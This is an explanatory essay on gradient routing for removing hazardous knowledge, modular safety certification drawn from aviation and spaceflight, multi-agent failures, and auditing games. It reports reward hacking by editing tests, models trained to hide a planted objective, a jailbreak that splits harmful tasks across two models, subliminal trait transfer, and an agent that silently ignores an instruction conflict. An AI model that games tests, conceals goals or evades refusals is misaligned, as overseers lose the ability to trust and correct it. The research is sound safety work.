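Suppose a tiny network has one general weight, g, and one weight in the hazard module, h. Its prediction of a hazardous fact is g + h, and the right answer is 1. Both weights start at 0, and each update adds 0.2 times the remaining error to every weight it changes. An ordinary first update raises both weights to 0.2, but if the example is labeled hazardous, only h rises and g stays at 0. After ten labeled examples, h is about 0.89, and deleting h returns the prediction to 0.

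### Forgetting forests

Cloud and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They labeled stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands, about a fifth of the data, as a stand-in for a hazard. They added neurons to some layers, routed selected words from the labeled stories to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. A little more training on other stories repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

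They compared this with two alternatives. Data filtering trains a new model without the labeled stories. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted text. To find out whether the knowledge was gone or only hidden, they retrained each model on 64 forest stories and measured how much of it the model recovered.

When every forest story was labeled, filtering resisted retraining best, and routing did about as well as RMU after a correction for its damage to general performance. But routing beat filtering when labels were incomplete. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a LessWrong post, reports that with half of the forest stories labeled, routing raised the loss on forest stories by about 0.5 and filtering by about 0.3. With a quarter labeled, the increases were about 0.25 and 0.15. Routing also made the model worse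 at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

The team then tried a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed just 20 tokens, including "virus," "RNA" and "vaccine," to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. The table gives the loss on each kind of text:

| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
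| The same, not counting the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

At first, deleting the module harmed the model's performance on general text more than on biology. The intended larger effect on biology appeared only after Cloud and colleagues had repaired the model with general text and retrained it on two hazardous examples. The model then gave the correct tokens about 17% less probability than before on biology, and about 3% less on general text. These results, which they call striking, suggest that knowledge of biology was concentrated in the module, but a drop of only 17% means the model retained much of its ability to predict hazardous text.

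### Absorption

The second row of the table shows that the loss rose almost as much on words that the researchers hadn't routed. Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for this tendency of the module to also learn related, unlabeled material.

The tiny network shows how this could work. After ten labeled examples, the module h makes most of the prediction and the remaining error is only 0.11, so an unlabeled example raises the general weight g by about 0.02 instead of 0.2. If labeled and unlabeled examples alternate from the start, g ends at about 0.31 and h at 0.69. Deleting h then removes more than two thirds of the prediction, although half of the examples had no label. If the labeled half were filtered out instead, the network would learn the whole prediction from the unlabeled half.

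For this to happen, the module has to be active when the network processes unlabeled text. In DEMix, an older design that Cloud and colleagues also tested, only one module per layer runs at a time. Whenever any forest stories lacked labels, deleting DEMix's forest module made the model better at forest stories, because the other module had learned from far more text.

Absorption can also spread further than developers want. In another experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream, but that number also became associated with "Oregon," "Texas" and "Sacramento." This spread is helpful if the labels missed part of a hazard, but it might also cause a module for dangerous virology to absorb some harmless medical knowledge.

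### Leakage, relearning and cost

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much unlabeled material escapes absorption. Cloud's original masks blocked gradients at the outputs of neurons, which also changed what earlier layers learned. Shilov's version, selective gradient masking, calculates every gradient normally and then sets those of the general weights to zero, as in the tiny network. It has separate rules for three kinds of data:

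| Data | Is the module on? | Do general weights learn? | Does the module learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled hazardous | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unlabeled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labeled safe | No | Yes | No |

The last rule teaches the network to manage without the module, so deleting it does less damage.

The researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the hazard. In one run, the training data included 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. By this definition, filtering has a leakage of 100%. Smaller models leaked more, so larger ones may leak less. But Spanish is unusually easy to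 tell apart from English, and the missing labels were random, so these figures are probably close to a best case.

In a harder test, Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, with biology as the hazard. An automatic classifier labeled whole articles, so plenty of biology remained in articles about medicine and chemistry. They compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. After deletion, the routed model was worse at biology than either filtered model. On the related subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one.

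They also measured how much biology text each model needed to get back to the level of a model trained on everything:

| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so the routed model needed two thirds as much biology data as an ordinary model is trained on in total. This is good evidence that most of the knowledge was gone, whereas RMU had mostly hidden it.

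Routing slowed this small model's general learning by 5–6%. That is far less than a reader of the LessWrong post about *Gradient Routing* had expected. The reader doubted that such methods could ever use less than ten times as much compute as ordinary training.

The evidence for how absorption works is less clear. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabeled Spanish changed the module much more than unlabeled English did. But the Spanish changed the general weights nearly as much as the English did, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. They suspect that the direction of these changes matters as well as their size.

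### A module for each hazard

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes GRAM, a method that gives each type of hazardous knowledge its own module so that developers can offer different versions of one model. For example, a hospital may need a version with knowledge of virology but not cyberattacks, while a security company may need the reverse.

The main test of GRAM on real data used a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, alongside 16 billion tokens of general text. With a module deleted, the model did about as badly on that module's subject as a model trained without the subject's data. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five versions tested,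 while GRAM needed one. The modules also worked in combination, so keeping or deleting each of the four allows 16 versions.

Roland and colleagues score a model on a kind of text by finding how far into training an ordinary model predicted that text equally well. A score of 1 matches the finished ordinary model, and 0.6 matches it 60% of the way through training. In an earlier test on children's stories, a filtered model scored 0.65 on a topic it had never seen, and GRAM scored 0.61 with that topic's module deleted. So when knowledge is "removed", the model is about as capable on that topic as a filtered model, which can still be fairly capable.

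With labels on only half of the data, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects, and filtering scored 0.85. With complete labels, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM. It trains a model on filtered data, then trains a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each hazard. The case for routing therefore depends heavily on how good the labels are.

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models with up to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between removed and retained subjects widened with size. But they measured that gap relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and they acknowledge in their summary that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A very large model might therefore be dangerous even if removing its module eliminated as much knowledge as filtering would have.

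### Auditing by removal

Instead of asking what a part does, an auditor can ask whether the hazard is absent once the part is gone, and test that without reading a single neuron:

1. Delete the module and measure what the model can still do on the hazardous subject.
2. Compare it with a model that never saw the hazardous data.
3. Train both on a fixed amount of hazardous text and compare how much they recover.
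4. Put the module back, to confirm that the knowledge was there.

Backup components can mislead an auditor who ablates a part to learn what it does. They are less of a problem with modules assigned in advance to hazardous knowledge, because the auditor needs to know whether deleting the module removes the hazard. If a backup takes over after the deletion, the hazard will still appear in testing.

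The third step matters because an auditor can't tell from outputs alone whether knowledge has been erased or only hidden. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) criticizes existing benchmarks for this weakness. Retraining is a stronger test, but its result depends on the amount of retraining. Roland and colleagues allowed about half a million tokens and expect that a more determined attacker could partly restore even a filtered model.

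An experiment on much larger models shows how much the third step can reveal. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, started with finished mixture-of-experts models, so hazardous knowledge was already spread through the weights. They added eight experts to every layer, used routing to move the knowledge into them, and deleted them. They then cleaned the remaining weights with RMU. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing gets 25%:

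| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, rest cleaned | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, after more training | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| More training with the experts in place, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

The new experts held hazardous knowledge, since putting them back into the cleaned Qwen model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. In Intern-S2, before cleaning, deleting the same number of randomly chosen experts barely changed the score. Studies of ordinary experts often lacked this control.

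In every model, deleting the experts accounted for less than half of the total drop in score, and cleaning accounted for the rest. The researchers then trained the models further on general instructions, leaving out the life-science portions. This returned two of the three models almost exactly to their scores before cleaning. The extra training could hardly have taught them so much hazardous biology, so the cleaning had probably hidden that knowledge rather than removed it.

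Jin and colleagues emphasize the last row, where Qwen rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%, while a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. That is an advantage for a developer who does all the training before release. But someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the deleted experts, so the row above is a better guide to what their training might restore. Moving knowledge into a module after training seems to work less well than keeping it there from the start.

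### Routing a behavior

Some unsafe behavior doesn't depend on hazardous knowledge. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried routing on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles and had it return both a solution and the code that tested it, so the model could cheat by changing the test. Their monitor caught only the crudest cheat, a test that always passes.

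When the researchers penalized answers that the monitor flagged, the model learned another way to cheat, and removed one of the puzzle's rules from the test in about 26% of answers. With routing, the monitor didn't affect the score and only determined which weights learned from an answer. The model cheated in up to 38% of answers during training, but almost never after the researchers deleted the module. A model trained without routing still cheated in about 22% of answers after the same deletion.

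Ward and colleagues call their own evidence for absorption weak. The monitor missed some kinds of cheating, and deleting the module seemed to remove every kind. But in this experiment the model had already found an easy way to cheat, so it hardly ever tried the kinds the monitor missed, and there was little to absorb. In small exploratory tests, they also didn't see the clear separation of gradients that Shilov's team had reported.

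Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on records of coding tasks, labeling only a fifth of the records that contained cheating. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the routed model with its module deleted never cheated on 99 tasks. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%, as did the original model. So deleting the module did more than undo what the model had learned from the cheating examples. Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring such an instruction may not be desirable. They trained only one model with each method, and the differences between the models were unclear without the prompt.

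### Hazards that nobody can label

The methods described so far require someone to name the hazard before training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) partly avoids this by isolating what a model learns from each source of data. A developer who later discovers that a source was dangerous could switch off the part of the network that learned from it. But someone still has to trace the hazard to a source, and related methods don't always remove everything. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) gave repeated documents their own neurons, but removing those neurons raised the loss on the documents to only about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them.

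General skills may also be enough to rebuild what a developer removed. Biology contains much of what someone needs to make a biological weapon, and Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate the two cleanly. In Jin's results, Intern-S2 scored 85.8% on biology and health subjects in a general exam after cleaning alone, but 68.2% after deletion and cleaning. On other subjects, the two versions were within a point of each other. Cloud and colleagues reply that routing still faces this tradeoff but might make it less severe, because it can target a narrower set of capabilities.

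A user can also supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to this, and they recommend using it alongside other defenses. A reader of Roland and colleagues' post asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could work out missing knowledge for themselves. Someone replied that it would, because a company that runs its own model could watch for users who feed it large amounts of virology, and because having to supply that material makes misuse more expensive. Such monitoring doesn't help once a model's weights are public.

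A disposition such as deception is even harder to assign to a module. Turner (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, a talk about the method, hoped that developers could isolate a model's understanding of human psychology, so that the model could help people without working out how to manipulate them. But that understanding comes from novels, news and ordinary conversation, and the same passage can teach a model to comfort someone or to mislead them. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a 2026 post, used directions in a model's activations instead of labels to decide what to route, and reported that this worked, but not in realistic settings.

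Labels for deception would probably also be missing where they matter most, because labelers don't notice the most successful deception. Absorption might catch some of it if obvious and subtle lies rely on the same features. An auditor would struggle to confirm this. The best test of removal compares the model with one that never saw the hazardous data, and nobody knows which documents to leave out to train a model that never learns to deceive.

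## Systems built from separately checked parts

Even if nobody can attribute deception to a single module, an auditor can check what each part of a system does and try to combine the results. The combined result is sound only if someone has also checked that each part gets what it needs from the others. Aircraft engineers have studied this problem for decades, and developers who build teams of AI agents now face it too.

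### Assumptions and guarantees

Computer scientists combine checks on parts with assume-guarantee reasoning, which in its simplest form has three lines:

1. Component A has property G as long as assumption P is true.
2. Component B makes P true.
3. Therefore A and B together have property G.

Suppose a hospital connects a scale to a program that calculates doses. The program multiplies the number it receives by 2, because the limit for the drug is 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The program's engineers show that it never exceeds the limit as long as it receives the patient's weight. The scale's engineers show that the scale sends the patient's weight. Neither team has to study the other's work. For a child of 20 kilograms, the scale sends 20 and the program orders the correct dose, 40 milligrams.

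The hospital then buys a new scale that sends the patient's weight in pounds. This still meets the written assumption, which only requires the scale to send the patient's weight. For the same child, the scale sends 44, and the program orders 88 milligrams, more than twice the limit. The rule is still valid, but the written assumption should have said that the weight must be in kilograms.

The earlier total of 495 checks included one check for each pair of modules. One check can be enough if the auditor only has to compare one module's assumptions with the other's guarantees. But the auditor won't find a conflict this way if it involves an assumption that nobody listed.

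Many components depend on each other, so checking each one by assuming the other works makes the reasoning circular. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, warns that such reasoning can be unsound. For example, suppose program A will eventually send a file if program B does, and B will eventually send one if A does. If both wait forever, each still fits its description, but no file is sent. Engineers can avoid this problem by making each guarantee depend only on what the other component has done so far. Neither component can then be the first to fail, because each keeps its guarantee as long as the other has not yet failed. Rushby reports a computer-checked proof for one rule of this kind.

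The rule also requires that components affect each other only through channels the engineers know about. Rushby notes in *Scientific Certification* that proofs about programs assume this, although components in real systems can also interact through shared resources. In *Compositional Assurance*, Rushby adds two more hidden channels: faults and the physical equipment that the components control.

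### The loss of Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a unit that measures the rocket's position and movement. Engineers had taken the unit almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

Part of the unit's software aligned its sensors before launch. The alignment served no purpose after liftoff, but it kept running for about 40 seconds. This was meant to let Ariane 4's engineers restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. They had used the feature once, in 1989, but Ariane 5 didn't need it.

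During those seconds, the software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed well below the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, so the number exceeded the limit and the conversion failed. The unit then shut down, as its specification required, and sent diagnostic data to the main computer. The main computer treated the data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that didn't exist.

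Several assumptions failed in those few seconds:

| Part of the system | What it relied on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Number conversion | The horizontal value stays within the limit | Ariane 5 exceeded the limit |
| Shutdown after an error | Errors come from random hardware faults, so the backup still works | The backup ran the same software and had just failed for the same reason |
| Main computer | The unit sends flight measurements | It sent diagnostic data |

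The engineers had found seven variables whose conversion might fail. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and because they reasoned that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This reasoning was wrong for the horizontal value. It also didn't appear in the code, so an outside reviewer was unlikely to notice it. The fault was delocalized, because a reader had to compare the code with Ariane 5's planned path to recognize it.

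The partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit on it. Simulations of the whole flight were the last chance to catch the fault, but the engineers replaced the real units with software models, partly because the units had already passed their own tests. The Inquiry Board accepted the engineers' reasons as technically valid, but objected that a system test should check the whole system for its particular use.

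According to the Inquiry Board, a ground test of the unit alone would have exposed the fault if the engineers had fed it simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight. Testing parts separately therefore doesn't fully explain the loss, because a separate test with the right specification would have been enough. The Board recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the code and comparing it with the limits of the equipment, and also testing the complete system with as much real equipment as possible.

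### Certifying aircraft software in parts

Older aircraft gave each function, such as the autopilot, its own computer. Newer ones use integrated modular avionics, in which many functions share computers and a network. This saves equipment but removes physical barriers that kept a fault in one function from affecting the others. Manufacturers would like to certify each function once and use it in many aircraft.

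Checking parts separately could save manufacturers a lot of work. If an aircraft has ten functions and each comes in three versions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations but only 30 versions to check. Bate and Kelly (2003), in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, considered justifying every possible configuration too expensive for all but the smallest systems. They proposed dividing the safety argument into modules that match those of the aircraft. This works only if the design keeps the functions from interfering with each other.

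Rushby begins with a reason to think that modular certification is impossible. Certification has to cover failures, and failures can make parts interact in ways they normally don't. Concorde's tires had two normal interfaces with the rest of the aircraft. They carried its weight along the runway, and they gave off heat after the wheels folded away. But a disintegrating tire could also puncture a fuel tank in the wing. An engineer who checked the tires only against those two interfaces would not have considered the fuel tanks.

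Rushby concludes that modular certification can't work for parts in general. It might work for software functions that share computers on a particular aircraft, under three conditions.

The first is partitioning, in which something outside the functions keeps them apart. Engineers can't rely on a broken program to stay out of another program's memory, so the operating system or network has to keep it out. A transformer's residual stream has no comparable barrier.

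Engineers also have to use assume-guarantee reasoning and include guarantees about what happens when a component fails. A thrust reverser, which helps a plane slow down after landing, may use data from the engine controller. To certify the reverser, engineers need to know what a faulty controller might send, and the reverser needs to respond safely if the data stop.

Rushby ranks these guarantees by level, with normal operation at level 0 and worse behavior at higher levels. If a fault moves the engine controller to level 1, where its data may be out of date, the thrust reverser may move to level 1 too. That change must not then push the controller to level 2, or one small fault could lead the two to degrade each other until both fail.

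Rushby therefore recommends interfaces in which no component can make another wait, even if some messages get lost. If a sender had to wait for the receiver to confirm that a message had arrived, a failed receiver could leave the sender waiting forever, and the failure would spread.

### What regulators accept

The main guidance for integrated modular avionics is DO-297, a 2005 industry standard. It divides the work into checking the shared platform, checking each application, checking all the applications together on the platform, and integrating the result into the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts the standard with some additions, according to its draft circular *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* uses the same standard.

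DO-297 requires an interface description to include more than a list of messages. The platform's developers must document the conditions under which its guarantees hold (its "usage domain"), and each application's developers must state how much memory, time and other resources it needs. If the platform is "composable," adding an application doesn't invalidate what engineers have already verified about the others, so they don't have to retest every existing application each time.

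Even when the FAA has approved a platform in advance, the company that installs it still has to show that it suits the aircraft, which limits the saving. Rushby (2011) describes DO-297 less favorably in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, writing that, apart from partitioning, it essentially requires each function to work both alone and on a fully loaded platform. The FAA still certifies only complete aircraft or engines, because many dangerous situations come from unexpected interactions between systems that engineers thought were separate. In one incident, false signals about the thrust reversers caused flaps on the front of the wings to retract during takeoff.

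Rushby also found that essentially all reported failures of flight software came from wrong requirements, and none from programming errors. Aviation has strict barriers between software modules and expensive checks on each one. Auditors of neural networks usually have neither reliable barriers nor precise requirements.

### Does safety belong to the whole system?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that nobody can judge the safety of a component in isolation. Engineers can measure how reliably a valve opens and closes, but whether it is safe depends on what flows through it and what else is in the plant.

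Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals, as engineers expected. The engineers who wrote the landing software had been told that such signals meant the lander had touched down, so the software shut off the engines and the lander fell. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

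If Leveson is right, an auditor can't certify a network by certifying its modules, but that isn't a reason to avoid building systems from modules. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, attribute the safety of air traffic control to deliberate decoupling. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, tightly limit how they hand aircraft from one sector to the next, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. Low coupling makes it easier to analyze the whole system, but doesn't remove the need to do so.

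Graydon and Bate study how to reuse evidence about components, and they accept much of this in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*. They discuss software that estimates how much fuel a truck has left. The software can't hurt anyone directly because it has no mass or energy, but a wrong estimate could lead the driver to run out of fuel, and some heavy vehicles are hard to control without engine power.

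Graydon and Bate argue that engineers can still reuse a component's safety evidence under three conditions. The component's guarantees must cover what the new system needs, the system must satisfy the component's stated assumptions, and analysts must find nothing else in the new setting that undermines the evidence. Checking the first two takes little work if the documents are good. The third requires an open-ended search, which they insist on because developers can't reliably list everything their software depends on. They reject methods that treat the written assumptions as complete.

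The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. An assume-guarantee check could have saved the Mars Polar Lander if someone had written down the assumption that the leg signals would occur only after touchdown, because the legs didn't guarantee that. Leveson doubts that engineers who look at components one at a time will think of such assumptions, and the Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander losses support that doubt. But once someone has thought of an assumption, checking it component by component can take little work.

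### Splitting a driving system

A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no interface between parts for auditors to check. Developers can instead use a perception network to report where things are and a separate planner to choose a path. In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (2020), Schwalbe and Schels recommend this kind of split to help satisfy ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. They would rather find the split inside a trained network than design it in advance. Their method looks for places where the network's activations represent something a person can name, such as a pedestrian, and divides the network there.

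Their experiment tested only the first step. They trained a small network to recognize 15 kinds of traffic sign, with 98.2% accuracy, and searched one of its layers for the digits on speed limit signs. For the digit 3, the best version of their search had an average overlap of 0.47 with the correct location, where 1 is perfect. They didn't split the network or measure whether splitting it would make a safety check easier.

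Splitting a self-driving car's software into perception and planning modules would let engineers reason about its safety in two parts. If perception detects every pedestrian, and the planner never chooses a path within a meter of a detected pedestrian, the car will stay at least a meter away from all of them. Engineers may be able to prove the claim about the planner, because it concerns positions and distances. But they can only estimate how often perception fails, because nobody can specify in terms of pixels what counts as a pedestrian.

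The rule still works with estimates. If perception fails in at most 10 of 100,000 situations and the planner in at most 1, then at least one of them fails in at most 11 of 100,000. But the planner affects which situations the car gets into. A new planner that chooses narrow streets more often will bring the car closer to people stepping out from behind parked vans. The perception network may fail more often there than in its tests, even though nobody has changed it. That would repeat the mistake made with Ariane 5, which reused a part that had worked under different conditions.

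### Teams of language-model agents

Many developers now divide work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools. One agent may plan a program, another write it and a third test it. The agents usually exchange ordinary text, so an auditor can read their messages without the methods researchers use to interpret activations.

In 2025 Cemri, Pan and colleagues examined how such teams fail in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They studied seven popular frameworks for building teams, and human experts worked out a list of 14 kinds of failure from records of the agents' work. A language model then applied the list to more than 1,600 records. The failures fell into three groups:

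| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | An agent repeats steps or doesn't know when to stop |
| Between agents | 32% | An agent doesn't ask about an unclear request |
| Checking the result | 24% | A tester approves a program that doesn't work |

In one case, a supervising agent told another to log in to a phone service with an email address. The second agent read the service's instructions, which called for a phone number, but used the email address anyway and didn't report the problem. Each agent's messages looked reasonable, so the auditor could find the fault only by comparing the supervisor's request with instructions that the supervisor hadn't seen.

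The 32% is probably a poor estimate of how many failures come from interfaces. About 13 points of it are cases in which an agent's actions didn't match its own reasoning, which someone could find by studying that agent alone. Without them, the share is about 19%. But the 32% may also leave out some interface failures. The study counts an agent that doesn't recognize when to stop under system design, though that agent may be missing information that another agent should have sent. The study also examined task failures in models that are now old, so the proportions might be quite different for unsafe behavior.

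*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a later study published by Kim and colleagues in December 2025, suggests that a team's structure affects how much it amplifies errors. The study compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Compared with a single agent, teams whose members worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator still amplified them 4.4 times. The coordinator could catch some mistakes before they spread, much as a check at an interface should. Every team structure did worse than a single agent on tasks where each step depended on the previous one.

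If the agents that write and review code in a team use the same model, they may miss the same faults. Ariane 5's backup unit had a similar weakness. The FAA lists errors common to identical modules among its concerns about shared avionics. Auditors should therefore be careful about counting agreement between copies of one model as independent evidence.

### Can an auditor trust readable messages?

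Readable messages help when the danger is visible in them, such as a date sent to a code-writing agent that has no use for it. But a harmful task can also be split into harmless messages. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that refused less. The weaker model broke a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, the capable model answered them, and the weaker one combined the answers. One such pair produced vulnerable code 43% of the time, while neither model alone did so more than 3% of the time, so an audit that tested the two models separately would have passed both.

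A message can also have effects unrelated to its apparent content. In *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 study, Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then trained another copy of the original model on the remaining lists. When they asked this copy for its favorite animal, it chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

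The same thing happened when the researchers started with a model that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. A copy of the original model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on numbers from harmless models. Neither people nor language models could reliably detect the trait by reading the data.

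The effect depended on whether the model producing the numbers and the model learning from them had started from the same or nearly the same weights. When the two models were unrelated, the trait generally didn't pass between them.

A tiny network shows why the starting point could matter. Suppose it has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Its answer to a question about numbers is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Training one copy to prefer owls raises b to 1, which also changes its answer about numbers to 1. Training a second copy to give that same answer raises both weights to 0.5, because they affect the answer equally. The second copy therefore acquires half of the first one's preference for owls without any training about owls. In an unrelated network, the weights that affect numbers might not affect the preference for owls, so the same training would leave that preference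 unchanged. Cloud, Le and colleagues proved a more general result for a single small training step.

This is a hidden channel of the kind Rushby warned about. The shared starting weights connect the two models, but no diagram of the system would show them as part of the interface. An auditor who read every number in the message would still have missed its effect.

The trait transferred when the researchers trained a model on the numbers, but not when they put the numbers in its prompt. The finding therefore doesn't mean that agents in a team secretly pass on traits whenever they exchange messages. The danger arises when developers train one model on another's output, which they often do to make a smaller model or improve a new version. To check that kind of interface, an auditor needs more than a sample of the text. They also need a record of which model produced the data, which base model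 that model came from and what else its developers had trained it to do.

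## Audits of models with planted hidden behavior

An auditor of a real model can't tell what the audit missed. In an auditing game, researchers plant a behavior in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it, much as software researchers planted faults in programs for reviewers to find. These games could directly test whether modules make audits easier, because the researchers know the right answer and can count the misses, false alarms and hours spent.

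### A model that games its grader

Most later auditing games build on one that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to give whatever answers it predicted its reward model would score highly. A reward model is a second network that grades answers during training in place of a person, and it can have flaws that the language model learns to exploit.

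*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this model based on Claude Haiku 3.5 and describes how the objective was trained into it. The model was first trained on invented documents about an invented paper from a University of Oxford group. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, and some were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

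The objective therefore shows up as dozens of small oddities. An auditor who gets a recipe with unexpected chocolate in it has to connect that oddity with others, or with what the model has learned about reward models, to identify the objective.

*AuditBench* reports that three of the four human teams in an auditing game found the model's hidden objective. So people can uncover a hidden objective in an ordinary, entangled network, but with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The game also had no harmless decoy models, so it couldn't measure false alarms, and no team could play again after learning the answer.

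### Agents in place of teams

Language-model agents can play the same auditing game many times, since each run starts without memory of the last. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model.

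The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%. Running more agents helps only if someone can recognize the right answer among the wrong ones. If each run has a 13% chance of success, ten independent runs would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but would also produce eight or nine wrong reports on average. The researchers had used this auditing game while developing the agent, so 42% may be too optimistic for other models.

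Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning, but their contributions are hard to separate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the earlier agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for those documents.

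Fraser-Taliente's team tried a different tool, made from two copies of the audited model. One copy turns an activation into a short description in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training used only generic text and rewarded the pair for accurate rebuilding. Agents with this tool found the root cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders trained on generic text didn't reliably help in any setting. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found one that mentioned known biases of reward models.

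That is good evidence that an auditor can read a hidden objective out of an entangled network, with some reservations. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details. The tool worked when the researchers applied it just before the middle of the network, but versions trained at a point two thirds of the way through it didn't mention reward models at all. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, the kind their tool supplies. The tool mostly helped agents explain individual oddities they had already found, and didn't help them find significantly more.

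Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all of the training data. The agents with all of the data assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. Dividing up the data made the audit easier because someone had already picked the right part. An auditor with a map of a network's modules would have to choose where to look without that help. A module labeled "medical advice" might lead the auditor to the missing recommendations to see a doctor and away from the reason they are missing.

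### Success rates by tool

A single planted objective can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some, such as flattery, show up in ordinary answers, while others are subtler or appear only in certain situations. One model quietly favors Russia's interests when discussing policy. Another gives only positive feedback when users say they work at Anthropic.

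The researchers started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They planted each behavior by training on either chats that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, either by showing it good answers to imitate or by using KTO, which also penalized answers that gave the behavior away.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool. In every run, the agent could also chat with the model:

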